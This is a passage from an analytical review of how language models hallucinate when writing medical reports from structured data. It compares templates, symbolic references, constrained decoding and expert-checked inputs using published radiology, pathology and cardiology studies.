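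The wording of the main rule matters too. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), a benchmark for medical calculations, includes a prompt for writing case reports from partial patient data. One sentence of that prompt contains both an instruction to focus only on the available data and an instruction to "supplement with reasonable and medically accurate details where appropriate". The second instruction is sensible for producing realistic test cases, but in a hospital it would amount to telling the model to hallucinate details about a patient.

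### Why a prompt is a soft restriction

At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | earlier tokens, record, instructions)

It does this by giving each token *w* a score, *z*(*w*), and converting the scores into probabilities:

p(*w*) = exp(*z*(*w*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*v*))

The sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. The record and the instructions can make an unsupported word very unlikely by changing the scores, but they cannot exclude it, because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. Many programs discard the least likely tokens before choosing one. This removes gibberish but will rarely remove a stock phrase such as "no pericardial effusion".

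If the rule for missing fields cuts the chance of that phrase from 60% to 1%, a department that writes 10,000 reports a year from records with this gap will still produce about 100 that contain it. At temperature zero, the model writes the phrase whenever it is the most likely continuation, so running the model again will not expose the mistake.

One sample report in *BTReport* has an error of this kind. It states that "the basal cisterns remain patent", meaning that the fluid-filled spaces at the base of the brain are open. The software does not assess these spaces, and Heras Rivera and Chen list them as a feature to add later. The statement is one of the most common in the hospital's own reports, so it may well have been in the style examples too. The error matters because in another case in the paper, the radiologist found the cisterns partly compressed, which can be a sign of dangerous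 pressure in the skull.

The model can also replace a value in the record with a more typical one. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), which proposes a way to verify figures in generated text, cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model an altered drug dose and the model sometimes "corrected" it. If this also happens with measurements, unusual values are most at risk, and these are often the reason for writing the report.

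### Filling a template and having a model rewrite it

Software can first insert the values into fixed sentences, producing a correct but clumsy draft, so that the model only has to improve the style.

Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, used this method on the records of children with suspected appendicitis at two German hospitals. They needed realistic notes to test a diagnostic system and did not intend them for patients' files. A template put the values into stiff first-person sentences. The small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 then rewrote each text under instructions not to "remove, change, or add any clinical facts".

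The researchers compared 31 of the rewritten texts with the original records, checking about 20 features in each. They found 21 errors in roughly 620 checks, or 3.4%:

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Feature left out | 10 |
| Feature contradicted | 7 |
| Value replaced by a vaguer description | 3 |
| Missing value written as zero | 1 |

Bateni and Abdolali describe this as high fidelity, which is true per feature, but 17 of the 31 texts (55%) had at least one error. In a smaller audit at the second hospital, 3 of 10 texts did. The most worrying error for clinical reports is the single missing value that became a zero. In the ultrasound record, the same error would change "not recorded" to "no fluid".

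The audit may also have missed errors, because it tested whether the listed features had survived, not whether the model had added new ones. In the one rewritten text the paper prints, the appendix "showed signs of being inflamed", but no variable in the system's list records inflammation. The template has fields for the appendix's appearance on ultrasound and its diameter, so the model probably added the diagnosis itself. The same text gives a count of 7.7 white blood cells per microliter, which is too low by a factor of a thousand. That mistake may have come from the template, since its published lines do not include the blood count.

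Rewriting doesn't rule out any type of error, because the model still produces every word freely. Its advantages over a direct prompt are that the model receives complete sentences that already state which fields are missing, and that the clinician can fall back on the template text if the rewrite looks doubtful. A stronger model would probably have an error rate below 3.4%, but it would be under the same soft restriction.

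### One sentence per fact, then merging

An older design splits the rewriting into small steps. Kasner and Dušek (2022), in *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation*, began with a template sentence for each fact, such as "Wildwood is a restaurant" and "Wildwood serves French food". One model ordered the sentences, a second decided which belonged together, and a third merged them into "Wildwood is a restaurant serving French food."

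Kasner and Dušek trained these models on 934,000 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. Software had split the paragraphs into simple sentences, and the models learned to put them back together. The training used no reference texts from the target domain, which is all that "zero-shot" means in the paper's title.

They tested the method on two public collections. One contains encyclopedia facts about people, places and things, and the other contains restaurant descriptions. They then counted the errors in 100 outputs by hand, and compared the three-step version with a single model that did everything at once. These are the counts for the versions trained on the cleaner part of the Wikipedia data:

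| Errors in 100 outputs | Encyclopedia, one step | Encyclopedia, three steps | Restaurants, one step | Restaurants, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Facts merged wrongly | 40 | 37 | 2 | 0 |
| Omissions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated facts | 6 | 1 | 41 | 0 |

Splitting the task removed most of the hallucinations, omissions and repetitions, but did little to stop the model from wrongly merging separate facts in the encyclopedia texts. For example, given that a person was born in a certain town and worked as a teacher, the model might write that the person taught in that town, although the input didn't include where they taught.

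The restaurant texts did not have this problem because all the facts in each text concern the same restaurant. The example ultrasound record is similar, since all its measurements belong to one heart. A report on three liver lesions, each with its own position and size, is closer to the encyclopedia facts. A merging error there could attach the largest diameter to the wrong lesion, and someone checking only the numbers would miss it because they would all be in the record.

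The models of 2022 were tiny by current standards, and today's would merge sentences far better. The design is still useful because developers can inspect the output of each step. If the software wrongly joins two facts, a developer can see whether the error came from the grouping or the merging. Developers can also prevent the software from ever combining certain fields.

### Having software insert the values

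If the model never writes the numbers, it cannot get their digits wrong. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, built a method on this idea and named it SymGen. The model receives the record but writes the name of a field wherever a value belongs, for example:

`The ejection fraction is reduced, at {ejection_fraction}.`

Ordinary software then replaces the name with 38%. It can also keep the link, so readers can hover over the number to see which field it came from.

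The model can still name the wrong field. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize 20 basketball games from long tables of statistics, and checked every reference by hand. More than 99.5% pointed to the right field. In tests on biographies and basketball summaries, up to 4% of the outputs, depending on the model and prompt, contained a reference that the software could not resolve and printed as "undefined". This failure is fairly safe because a clinician is unlikely to overlook a sentence like "The ejection fraction is undefined."

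A bigger weakness is that the text around the values can be wrong, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge. If a patient's ejection fraction is abnormal, "The ejection fraction is normal, at {ejection_fraction}" puts the correct number in a false sentence. "There is no pericardial effusion" contains no reference, so the software has nothing to insert or reject. The model can also ignore the instruction and type a number itself. A hospital could block that by rejecting any draft with a digit outside a reference, but invented findings usually contain no digits, so this check would miss them.

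The method reduces fluency only slightly. The biographies scored about as well as ordinary output when the prompt included two examples, while the basketball summaries mostly scored somewhat lower. Without examples, GPT-3.5's biographies were worse than its ordinary ones. This matters to hospitals that have no finished reports to use as examples.

The links also make checking faster. Sixty volunteers looked for errors in basketball summaries, some of which contained a wrong statistic. With the links, they took 20% less time on average but were no more likely to find the errors.

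### Limiting the words the model can choose

Constrained decoding turns the soft restriction into a hard one. At each step, the software compares the possible tokens with a permitted set, gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

p′(*w*) = p(*w*) / Σ p(*v*) if *w* is permitted, and p′(*w*) = 0 if it is not

Here the sum runs only over the permitted tokens. No instruction is involved, so the model cannot disregard it.

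Niu, Kaviani and colleagues applied this to CT reports for lung cancer screening in *Development and Validation of a Dynamic-Template-Constrained Large Language Model* (2024). Their system turns radiologists' free text into a structured record with 28 fields, which is the reverse of report writing, but the mechanism is the same. For the field "lobe", the model's first token has to begin one of the listed answers, such as "right upper lobe", "left upper lobe" or "lingula". If the first token is "right", the software drops every answer that starts differently, and it repeats this after each token until one answer is complete. Every list includes "null", for information missing from the report.

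On reports from the first of two hospitals, the method raised the largest Llama 3.1 model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false values, from 87.2% to 97.6%. Niu and colleagues' report that their system produces no content hallucinations is true only in the sense that it cannot give an answer outside the list. A model can still choose the wrong value from the list, and the smallest Llama model scored only 80.3% under the same restriction.

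A hard restriction can force an error. The published list of lobes includes "right lower lobe" twice and leaves out "left lower lobe". This must be a misprint, because the results include nodules in the left lower lobe. If the software had contained the same mistake, the model could not have given the correct answer for those nodules. It would have had to output another lobe or "null", and the rescaling would have made that answer look as confident as any other.

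In report writing, the permitted set can come from the patient's record. After "The ejection fraction is", the software would allow only "38%", so the model could not write a wrong value there. But when only one value is permitted, the software might as well insert it directly, as in SymGen.

Free prose is much harder to restrict in this way. The words "no", "pericardial" and "effusion" all have legitimate uses in an ultrasound report, and only their combination is unsupported. To exclude it, developers would have to specify which sentences the model can write for each state of the record, which would mean writing most of a template system. The method also requires control over how the model chooses its tokens. Niu and colleagues could not apply it to GPT-4o because they had no access to that model's code.

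### Deciding the findings before writing

Another option is to decide what the report will state before writing it. *CLASP* (Khan, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) does this for breast cancer pathology reports generated from images of tissue slides. The paper first measures how strongly an ordinary report generator favours common phrases. The findings in the generator's reports scored 43.2% on F1, compared with the 40.3% it would have scored by writing the four most frequent findings in every report, whatever the slide showed. A classifier that used the same images but wrote no text scored 49.9%, so the generator lost some of the information in writing the reports.

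In CLASP, separate components choose the report's length, its findings and the sentence for each finding, and a small network then writes the text. Developers can also tell the system to withhold a variable. For instance, reports often state whether a tumor has hormone receptors, although ordinary stained slides do not show this. Khan and colleagues write that withholding becomes "a guarantee rather than a hope". With receptor status withheld, the reports contradicted patients' clinical records 23% less often than reports the same network wrote without the components' decisions. That is useful, but most of the contradictions remained. A verified record already provides the list of findings, and a developer could withhold pericardial effusion in the same way if the record does not mention it.

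*MRI2Rep* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no language model to write the final text. It trains a network to turn a liver scan into a short sequence of labels from a vocabulary of 24. One label describes the liver as normal or scarred. Each finding then gets three more labels, for its type, its position and whether there are one, two, several or diffuse lesions. Software converts the labels into sentences such as "A single observation consistent with definite HCC is identified in the right posterior sector", where HCC is the most common kind of liver cancer.

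In this last step, the software picks at random from several paraphrases of each template, although the paper calls the step deterministic. A language model had produced the paraphrases in advance from 2,000 of the hospital's reports, so that readers wouldn't recognize the computer's reports by their fixed wording. A clinician could review all the paraphrases before any patient's scan arrives, which is not possible with sentences that a model writes for each patient.

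Two radiologists judged 100 reports against the scans, without knowing that 40 came from the system and 60 from their colleagues. They found 75% and 70% of the system's reports acceptable, compared with 95% and 100% of their colleagues' reports. With only 40 system reports, a result of 75% is compatible with a true rate between about 60% and 86%. Li, Yang and colleagues also report almost perfect agreement between the radiologists, with a kappa of 0.97. Kappa cannot exceed the share of reports on which the radiologists agree, and their acceptance rates imply that this share was at most 95%, so the reported kappa must be wrong.

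The templates rendered the labels faithfully, but the labels were often wrong. When Li, Yang and colleagues matched lesions by type and position on 383 test scans, the F1 score was only 29.4%. The system reported at least one lesion in nearly a third of the patients who had none (specificity 68.4%). In one example, it describes two active tumors where the radiologist saw only traces of earlier treatment. The incorrect sentences are as fluent and professional as the correct ones. Verified variables would remove this source of error, but the small vocabulary would still limit the reports. It has no labels for size, for example, so a report cannot state whether a lesion measures 8 mm or 80 mm.

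### The case for templates alone

If fixed sentences can produce reports that radiologists accept, and the data are already in a table, a hospital may not need a language model to write the reports. A template system cannot invent a finding, alter a value or omit a field unless its programmers made a mistake. In the tests by Kasner and Dušek, printing the template sentences one after another produced no hallucinations or omissions on the automatic measure. A template system also produces the same report from the same data every time, and the hospital doesn't have to send patient data to an outside company.

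Giving each field its own sentence largely answers the usual objection that programmers must plan for every combination of values. In the ultrasound example, suppose ejection fraction and diameter can each be normal or abnormal, regurgitation has three grades, pericardial effusion has four codes, and an earlier study is either available or not. These values can combine in 96 ways (2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2), but the system needs only 13 sentences (2 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 2), plus a few more if measurements can be missing. A cardiologist could read and approve them all in a few minutes.

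The objection is stronger for larger records. The endometriosis form in the previous section has 185 fields, and a report with a separate sentence for each would make the few that matter hard to find. A good report groups related findings, puts the important ones first and leaves out normal results that nobody asked about. Programmers can write rules for this, but the rules would again have to cover many combinations, because whether one finding deserves a mention often depends on several others. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues add that templates take a lot of manual work, suit only one domain and may sound robotic. The MRI2Rep study somewhat weakens the point about sounding robotic, since its readers reported no systematic way of spotting the computer's reports.

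A language model can do much of the manual work without writing any reports itself. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) had a model write a Python program that turns data into text by fixed rules. On encyclopedia facts, the program's output scored higher for quality than text the same model wrote directly. It also contained fewer hallucinations than the output of BART, a smaller language model fine-tuned on the task. The program runs on a single ordinary processor in a fraction of the time.

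A follow-up, *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), used several cooperating models to write the program. It found that language models still write more fluently than the program, and warned that the program can produce false statements and needs thorough testing before use. A fault in such a program would affect every patient whose record triggers the faulty rule, whereas a model's errors are scattered. But a programmer can find the fault by running test records before the first real report, and correct it permanently.

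For a short, stable record like the ultrasound example, templates therefore seem the better choice. A hospital that uses a language model there accepts some risk of invented details in exchange for slightly smoother prose. The model is more useful when it has to select from dozens of findings and relate them to one another. Even then, software can insert the numbers and print the fixed sentences for missing fields, so the model writes only the parts that need judgment.

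## How much grounding reduces invented content

A model that receives only a checked table has less to interpret and should invent less. The size of this effect is hard to find in the literature. Many research groups have built systems that write from extracted values, but they usually compare these systems with others that also differ in model, training data and prompt. No published study seems to have changed only the input, and none isolates the effect of having an expert check the values.

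### The comparison that would settle the question

The experiment itself would be simple. One model would write three reports on each patient, following the same instructions each time:

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| A | The source material, such as notes, images or an earlier free-text report |
| B | Variables that software extracted from this material, unchecked |
| C | The same variables after a qualified person has checked them |

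The difference between A and B would measure the effect of structured input, and the difference between B and C the effect of checking.

Scoring the reports would take more care, because changing the input also changes what counts as a hallucination. Suppose the examiner wrote in the notes that there was no pericardial effusion, but the table has no entry for it. The notes support the sentence "There is no pericardial effusion" in version A, but the same true sentence counts as a hallucination in version B. A narrow table could therefore raise the hallucination rate without making any report worse.

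Correcting a wrong value in the input data makes the report more accurate but doesn't change its hallucination rate. To measure both, reviewers would have to judge every report twice, once against its input and once against a fresh expert reading of the case.

The number of patients a study needs depends on how common hallucinations are. To detect a fall in hallucinations from 40% to 20% of reports, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, researchers need about 80 reports per version. For a fall from 2% to 1%, they need about 2,300. Using the same patients for every version reduces these numbers somewhat. A small study can therefore detect a large improvement over a poor baseline, but it cannot rank two good systems.

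### Writing from findings or straight from the image

The study that comes closest to comparing A with B used chest X-rays. In *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026) built CheXTR, a system that first predicts a list of findings, each with a name, a location and attributes such as severity. A fixed template or a small language model then writes the report from the list. For comparison, they trained a system of the same size (2 billion parameters) on the same number of images to write reports directly from the images.

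| | Image to report | Language model writing from the list | Template filled from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for findings, main collection | 0.540 | 0.606 | 0.626 |
| F1 for findings, outside collection | 0.528 | 0.549 | 0.556 |
| GREEN, main collection | 0.309 | 0.320 | 0.289 |
| GREEN, outside collection | 0.526 | 0.586 | 0.510 |

The list clearly improved the F1 score on the main collection, but the gain on the outside collection was small enough to be due to chance. The template did slightly better than the language model working from the same list, though this difference is also within the margin of error. The model may have added or lost a few findings while writing.

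GREEN is a score from a model judge that falls with each clinically significant error. The language model scores higher than the template on GREEN, but the score can be misleading. On the outside collection, a fixed text declaring every patient normal scored 0.615, higher than any of the three systems.

These results don't give a hallucination rate, because F1 can rise when a system misses fewer findings as well as when it invents fewer. The two designs also differ in training. CheXTR learned from findings that another model had sorted into names, places and attributes, while the comparison system learned only from the wording of the reports. Nobody checked the predicted lists before the writing began, so the study has no version C.

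### BTReport and its 129 brain scans

BTReport, whose prompt appeared in the previous section, does not show the language model any images. Heras Rivera and Chen tested it on 129 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, who each had an MRI scan and a radiologist's report.

Software computes 22 features from each scan. It warps an atlas of a healthy brain to fit the patient's, which provides anatomical labels even where the tumor has distorted the tissue. It combines these labels with an outline of the tumor to obtain volumes, the number of lesions and the regions involved. To measure midline shift, it transfers a hand-drawn midline from the atlas to the patient's brain and measures how far it deviates from the straight midline of an undisturbed brain.

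The researchers compared several features with the radiologists' reports, using two programs to outline the tumors:

| Feature | Older outlining program | Newer outlining program |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the tumor, accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Involvement of the cortex, accuracy | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Compression of the ventricles, accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Midline shift, average error | 1.26 mm | 1.21 mm |
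| Number of lesions, average error | 1.48 | 0.41 |
| Tumor volume, average error | 1.80 cm³ | 2.00 cm³ |

The software never mistook the side of the tumor, and its average error in midline shift was small. But the standard deviation of that error was about 2.6 mm, so some patients must have had much larger errors. These errors matter most when the shift is close to 5 mm, because the model is prompted to describe shifts below that limit as absent.

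Heras Rivera and Chen scored the finished reports with TBFact, in which a model judge splits the generated report and the radiologist's report into single claims and looks for each claim in the other report. Precision is the share of generated claims that the radiologist's report supports, and recall is the share of the radiologist's claims that appear in the generated report.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
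|---|---|---|---|
| BTReport with gpt-oss-120B, newer outlines | 0.412 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| BTReport with gpt-oss-120B, older outlines | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.313 |
| BTReport with Llama 3.1 70B, older outlines | 0.377 | 0.274 | 0.295 |
| AutoRG-Brain | 0.282 | 0.186 | 0.196 |
| Seg-to-Exp | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.098 |

BTReport outperforms the other two systems by a wide margin, but the gap does not measure the effect of grounding, because both of those systems also use extracted features. AutoRG-Brain outlines abnormal regions, matches them to the anatomy and passes them to a fine-tuned model. Seg-to-Exp gives a language model little more than the share of the tumor in each brain region. BTReport supplies more of the facts that radiologists usually report, and Heras Rivera and Chen attribute the improvement to both these features and the style examples in the prompt.

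The test also had no version C, because nobody checked the values for each patient.

TBFact compares the generated report with what a radiologist chose to write, not with the input, so a precision of 0.41 does not mean that the model invented 59% of its claims. In one published example, BTReport gives the volume of swelling around the tumor as 84 mL and adds that there is no tonsillar herniation (slippage of the lowest part of the brain through the opening at the base of the skull). The radiologist mentioned neither, so TBFact does not distinguish between them. However, the volume comes from the software's measurements, while none of the fields named in the prompt covers herniation, so the second statement is probably a hallucination.

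The score can also err in the model's favor. If a model wrote the stock sentence about open basal cisterns without any evidence for it, the model would still get credit for every patient whose radiologist had written the same.

Comparing the first two rows gives the most useful evidence on data quality, because the language model and patients are the same and only the program that outlined the tumors differs. With the newer program, F1 rose from 0.313 to 0.359, or about two and a half standard errors. Most of the gain was in precision. Better lesion counts are the most likely explanation, since the errors in volume and ventricular compression did not shrink. A false second tumor in the data can produce several false sentences about its size, location and appearance.

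This supports the idea that better values make better reports, although the improvement came from better software, not from a person checking each case. Heras Rivera and Chen built a website where radiologists can mark hallucinations and missing features in each report, but had not collected any ratings when they published.

### RadGPT finds more tumors and raises more false alarms

*RadGPT* (Bassi, Yavuz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing grounded with ungrounded systems. The system outlines tumors of the liver, kidneys and pancreas on CT scans, measures them by fixed rules and fills in a template. Llama 3.1 can then rewrite the result in a particular hospital's style, using ten of that hospital's reports as examples.

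To build a public collection of 9,262 scans with reports, the researchers had 12 radiologists correct the outlines, adding missed tumors and deleting false ones, before the system wrote the reports. This is close to writing from verified variables. But they left the outlines uncorrected when they tested the system against five models that generate text directly from the scan.

These are the results on scans from a hospital whose data none of the systems had trained on:

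| | RadGPT | Five end-to-end models |
|---|---|---|
| Small pancreatic tumors reported | 76.9% | 0–27.5% |
| Small kidney tumors reported | 92.0% | 4.0–24.3% |
| Small liver tumors reported | 79.6% | 0–10.9% |
| False reports of a pancreatic tumor | 23.4% | 0–26.9% |
| False reports of a kidney tumor | 21.7% | 0–25.4% |
| False reports of a liver tumor | 26.6% | 0–15.0% |

The last three rows give the share of patients without such a tumor whose report still described one. RadGPT found far more of the real tumors, but it also reported a nonexistent tumor in more than a fifth of the healthy organs. Most of its rivals did so less often, so RadGPT would rank near the bottom if only invented findings were counted.

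Any test of grounding needs to count missed findings as well as invented ones, because ranking models by false alarms alone would be misleading. Merlin, the model with no false alarms in any organ, missed more than 80% of the tumors, and a program that always printed "no tumor" would match its record on false alarms. Another rival, CT-CHAT, reported a pancreatic tumor in 27.5% of the patients who had one and in 26.9% of those who didn't, so its statements about pancreatic tumors had almost no diagnostic value.

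RadGPT's false tumors must have come from the outlines rather than from hallucination by the language model, because Bassi and colleagues report that the rewritten reports and the template reports had the same diagnostic accuracy. A radiologist who reviewed the template reports for 23 scans found that 31 of the 41 tumors they described were real, including 23 of 25 in the liver and kidneys but only 8 of 16 in the pancreas. Someone who checked the outlines before the reports were written could have deleted the ten false tumors and kept them out of the reports. Bassi and colleagues did not measure how many false tumors remain after such a check.

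RadGPT's advantage in finding tumors may also come from how its outlining software was trained. The software learned from scans on which people had marked every point of each tumor, which is much more detailed training than the end-to-end models get from the text of reports. This training may matter more than having a list of findings between image and text.

### Expert outlines against automatic ones

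*Reading the Mask* (Sharma, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of breast MRI, comes nearest to comparing versions B and C. The researchers used a public collection of 1,506 patients with breast cancer, which includes two outlines of each patient's tumor, one by experts and one by software. From each outline they computed measurements such as the tumor's roundness and how fast it took up contrast dye, and used fixed thresholds to turn these into radiologists' standard terms. Llama 3.3 then described each record in prose, with ten hand-written examples in the prompt and an instruction to add nothing.

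A program extracted the fields from the descriptions, and 21,080 of 21,084 matched the records. The other four were the program's errors, because the model had written that fast enhancement "is not seen" and the program missed the negation. The program found no hallucinations, but it checked only for sizes, sides and locations, which the records never supplied. It would have missed an invented remark about the skin or the lymph nodes. Many patients also had identical records, so the model wrote only 352 different texts for the 3,012 outlines, which makes the sample smaller than it seems.

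Although the texts were equally faithful, their content depended heavily on the outline. Terms from the automatic and expert outlines agreed at 0.832 where other experts had graded the automatic outline as good, but at 0.549 where the software had missed the tumor. With the expert outlines, 1,313 tumors counted as a mass, compared with 1,150 with the automatic ones. The two outlines therefore gave different answers for at least 163 patients (11%) on whether the tumor was a mass, the most basic question in the record, and readers could not have detected this from the text.

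As with the chest X-ray system IHRAS, a high faithfulness score did not show whether the input was correct. The study does not quite isolate the effect of verified variables, though, because the experts drew the outlines but did not check the resulting terms. Some of these terms are debatable even with a perfect outline. For example, Sharma and colleagues judge the tumor's margin by its surface-to-volume ratio, which is higher for small tumors whatever their margin looks like.

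They also report that a fixed template was as faithful as the language model. The model's only possible advantage was more natural wording, which they did not test with readers.

### Adding structure but keeping the source

In other studies, the model receives extracted or marked facts along with the source material. These facts may direct its attention, but the model can still interpret the rest of the material freely.

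Koohi Habibi Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*, ran the cleanest experiment of this type. They had GPT-4o summarize 15 discharge notes of heart patients twice each, once as plain text and once with the detailed medical terms highlighted by software. The only other difference was that the second prompt told the model to focus on the highlighted information.

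The summaries of the highlighted notes contained 2 false items among 870, and those of the plain notes 3 among 795. These counts are almost no evidence about whether highlighting reduces hallucination. The researchers calculated a statistical power of 0.06, which means they would have missed a real difference of this size 94% of the time. A proper test would need about 78,000 items. The two errors they describe in the plain summaries are rather mild. In one, the model changed "or" to "and" between two possible diagnoses, and in the other it called the protein troponin T an enzyme.

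The highlights had a much clearer effect on omissions. Of 513 important facts in the notes, the plain summaries left out 62 and the highlighted ones left out 21. The highlighted version was more complete for 13 of the 15 notes and equally complete for the other two, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. The main weakness is that the first author, who had helped develop the highlighting method, scored the summaries, and the paper does not mention blinding.

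*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested several general-purpose models on the same medical images with and without clinical context. With context, the share of answers containing hallucinations fell from 83.5% to 67.4%, although the published counts for the first figure (1,026 of 1,260) give 81.4%. Most of the hallucinations were fabricated findings. Even with context, the models still had to read the images. The models tested, which included Gemini 2.0, are now old, so current models are unlikely to show a drop of the same size.

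Liang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Clinically-Grounded Two-Stage Framework for Renal CT Report Generation*, also supplied both image and features. One network predicted features of a kidney lesion, such as its size and side, from a single CT slice. A fine-tuned model then wrote a report sentence from the features and the slice. The dataset was small, with 130 lesions from 97 patients. The researchers scored the sentences only with ROUGE and a similar measure of wording (ROUGE-1 was about 28 out of 100). They did not count hallucinations or test the model without the features, so the study cannot show whether the features helped.

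In their published example, the features describe a 1.78 cm lesion and state that it is not a mass, but the target sentence describes a 3.6 cm mass that contains calcium deposits and extends into a back muscle. Some of this may be visible on the slice. But if many training pairs look like this one, fine-tuning teaches the model to ignore the supplied values and add details of its own.

### One hallucination in 60 heart-ultrasound reports

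The lowest direct count of hallucinations in finished reports comes from a heart hospital in Xiamen, China. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 explain ultrasound results to patients in plain language. Two clinicians reviewed 60 of these reports and found one hallucination, in which the model inferred from an isolated problem with the heart's electrical conduction that the patient needed a pacemaker.

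Besides the structured findings of the new examination, the model received the patient's medical history, the current diagnosis or reason for referral, and an earlier ultrasound report. The conduction problem must have come from the history or the diagnosis, since an ultrasound does not record the heart's electrical activity. If the model had received only the measurements, nothing in its input would have prompted it to mention a pacemaker, but it also couldn't have told patients whether their hearts had improved since the last examination.

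One case in 60 is 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04% to 8.9%. The clinicians would have needed about 300 reports with no hallucinations to show that the rate was below 1%. Puttkammer and colleagues found a rate of 1.0% in 513 radiography reports, with an interval from 0.4% to 2.3%, about a fifth as wide.

The upper limit of 8.9% is far below the 42% of emergency summaries that contained a hallucination in the San Francisco study. Grounding may explain part of the gap, but at least two other differences may also contribute. DeepSeek-V3.2 is more than two years newer than the version of GPT-4 used in San Francisco. The San Francisco reviewers also counted unrecorded follow-up advice as hallucination, whereas the Xiamen prompt asked for general suggestions, so the clinicians there had no reason to count those as hallucinations.

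Those suggestions were also the weakest part of the reports. On a scale from 1 to 5, the clinicians rated data accuracy 4.82, completeness 4.77 and interpretation 4.65, but recommendations only 3.92. The scores fall as the text moves further from the recorded facts. A strict count of everything the input did not support would probably have produced many more than one hallucination.

Sun and colleagues did not run the model without the structured findings. They attribute the low rate to the structured input and the reports' fixed format, but this explanation, though plausible, is untested. They state that the result does not establish safety for routine use. In the second part of their study, a clinician reviewed all the reports before the 100 patients received them.

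### What the designs support together

None of these studies justifies a claim that grounding reduces hallucinations by a particular percentage. Together, though, they give a fairly consistent picture of where false statements come from. A simple sum helps to see it:

false statements per report ≈ *n* × *e* + *h*

Here *n* is the number of values the report states, *e* is the share of them that are wrong, and *h* is the average number of false statements the model adds itself.

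In the earlier example, 2% of the values in a 20-field record are wrong, so the table contributes 0.4 false statements per report. If the model adds a false statement to one report in 60, as in Xiamen, it contributes about 0.02. The checker in that example, who corrects three out of four errors, would reduce the table's contribution to 0.1. At the upper limit of the Xiamen interval, *h* would be about 0.09, so the model and the checked table would contribute about equally.

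The 2% is an assumption, but RadGPT's results show that unchecked values can do as much harm in practice. It reported ten false tumors in 23 scans, or 0.43 per report. GPT-4 produced a similar number of hallucinations, 0.48 per summary, when it wrote from free text in San Francisco. The two figures count different things, and many of the San Francisco hallucinations were harmless, but a system that writes from an unchecked table can still be unsafe even if its language model rarely invents anything.

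The case for restricting the model to a short list of values is therefore reasonably good, even without a controlled trial. Faithfulness was high wherever researchers measured it directly on such lists, and templates did as well or better. The case for expert checking is indirect and rests on BTReport's better scores with better outlines, the changed descriptions in the breast study and the false tumors that RadGPT passed on. All three show that wrong values lead to wrong reports, but not how many of those values a busy clinician would catch.

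The team in Xiamen could run the missing experiment with little extra work, because it already has a written history, an earlier report and structured findings for each of 60 patients, and two clinicians who know how to review the results. If the same model wrote the reports again from free text alone, 60 patients would be enough to reveal a difference as large as the one between 42% and 2%.

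## Errors that remain when every input is correct

Suppose that a cardiologist has checked the example record and found all three values correct: an ejection fraction of 38%, a left ventricle of 62 mm and moderate mitral regurgitation. The other two fields are still empty. Any mistake in the report must then come from the writing step, which can still go wrong in at least eight ways:

| Error | Faulty sentence | Problem |
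|---|---|---|
| Negative finding drawn from silence | "There is no pericardial effusion." | The record has no entry for effusion. |
| Invented comparison | "Left ventricular function has worsened." | There is no earlier study to compare with. |
| Unsupported cause | "The findings indicate ischemic cardiomyopathy." | The record contains nothing about the coronary arteries. |
| Unrequested advice | "Coronary angiography is recommended." | Neither the record nor the prompt mentions further tests. |
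| Wrong severity word | "The ejection fraction is severely reduced, at 38%." | The usual scale reserves "severe" for values below 30%. |
| Unit or calculation error | "The left ventricular diameter is 6.2 mm." | 62 mm is 6.2 cm. |
| Facts wrongly merged | "The left ventricle is moderately enlarged, with mitral regurgitation." | "Moderate" describes the leak, not the ventricle. |
| Omission | "The left ventricle is enlarged, with an ejection fraction of 38%." (the whole report) | The leak and the gaps in the record are missing. |

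Ischemic cardiomyopathy is a weakening of the heart muscle caused by narrowed or blocked coronary arteries, and coronary angiography is an X-ray examination of those arteries.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls hallucinations "intrinsic" if they contradict the input and "extrinsic" if they add something to it. The diameter of 6.2 mm is an intrinsic hallucination, and anyone who compares it with the record will see the mistake. The sentences about effusion, worsening, cause and advice are extrinsic and harder to catch, because they contain no value to compare.

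### How often models err on correct data

Studies of data-to-text generation outside medicine give a rough base rate for such errors, because they check each text only against the data supplied. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) collected new records of five kinds, including weather data, phone specifications and ice hockey results. They used zero-shot prompts to have three open 7-billion-parameter models write short texts from these records, with an instruction not to add any information. Crowdworkers found at least one error in 76% to 86% of these texts, depending on the model, and in 61% of those by GPT-3.5.

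The type of error depended on the record. The long weather forecasts averaged more than eight errors each. Texts based on simple lists of facts about a person, place or thing rarely contradicted the data (0.11 times per text) but averaged 1.01 statements that nobody could check against it. A five-field ultrasound record is more like the simple lists. The model has little to misread, but five fields don't contain enough information to fill a report of normal length.

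In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) gave GPT-3.5 seven linked facts at a time, centered on one person. Of 210 texts, 31 (15%) contained information not among the seven facts.

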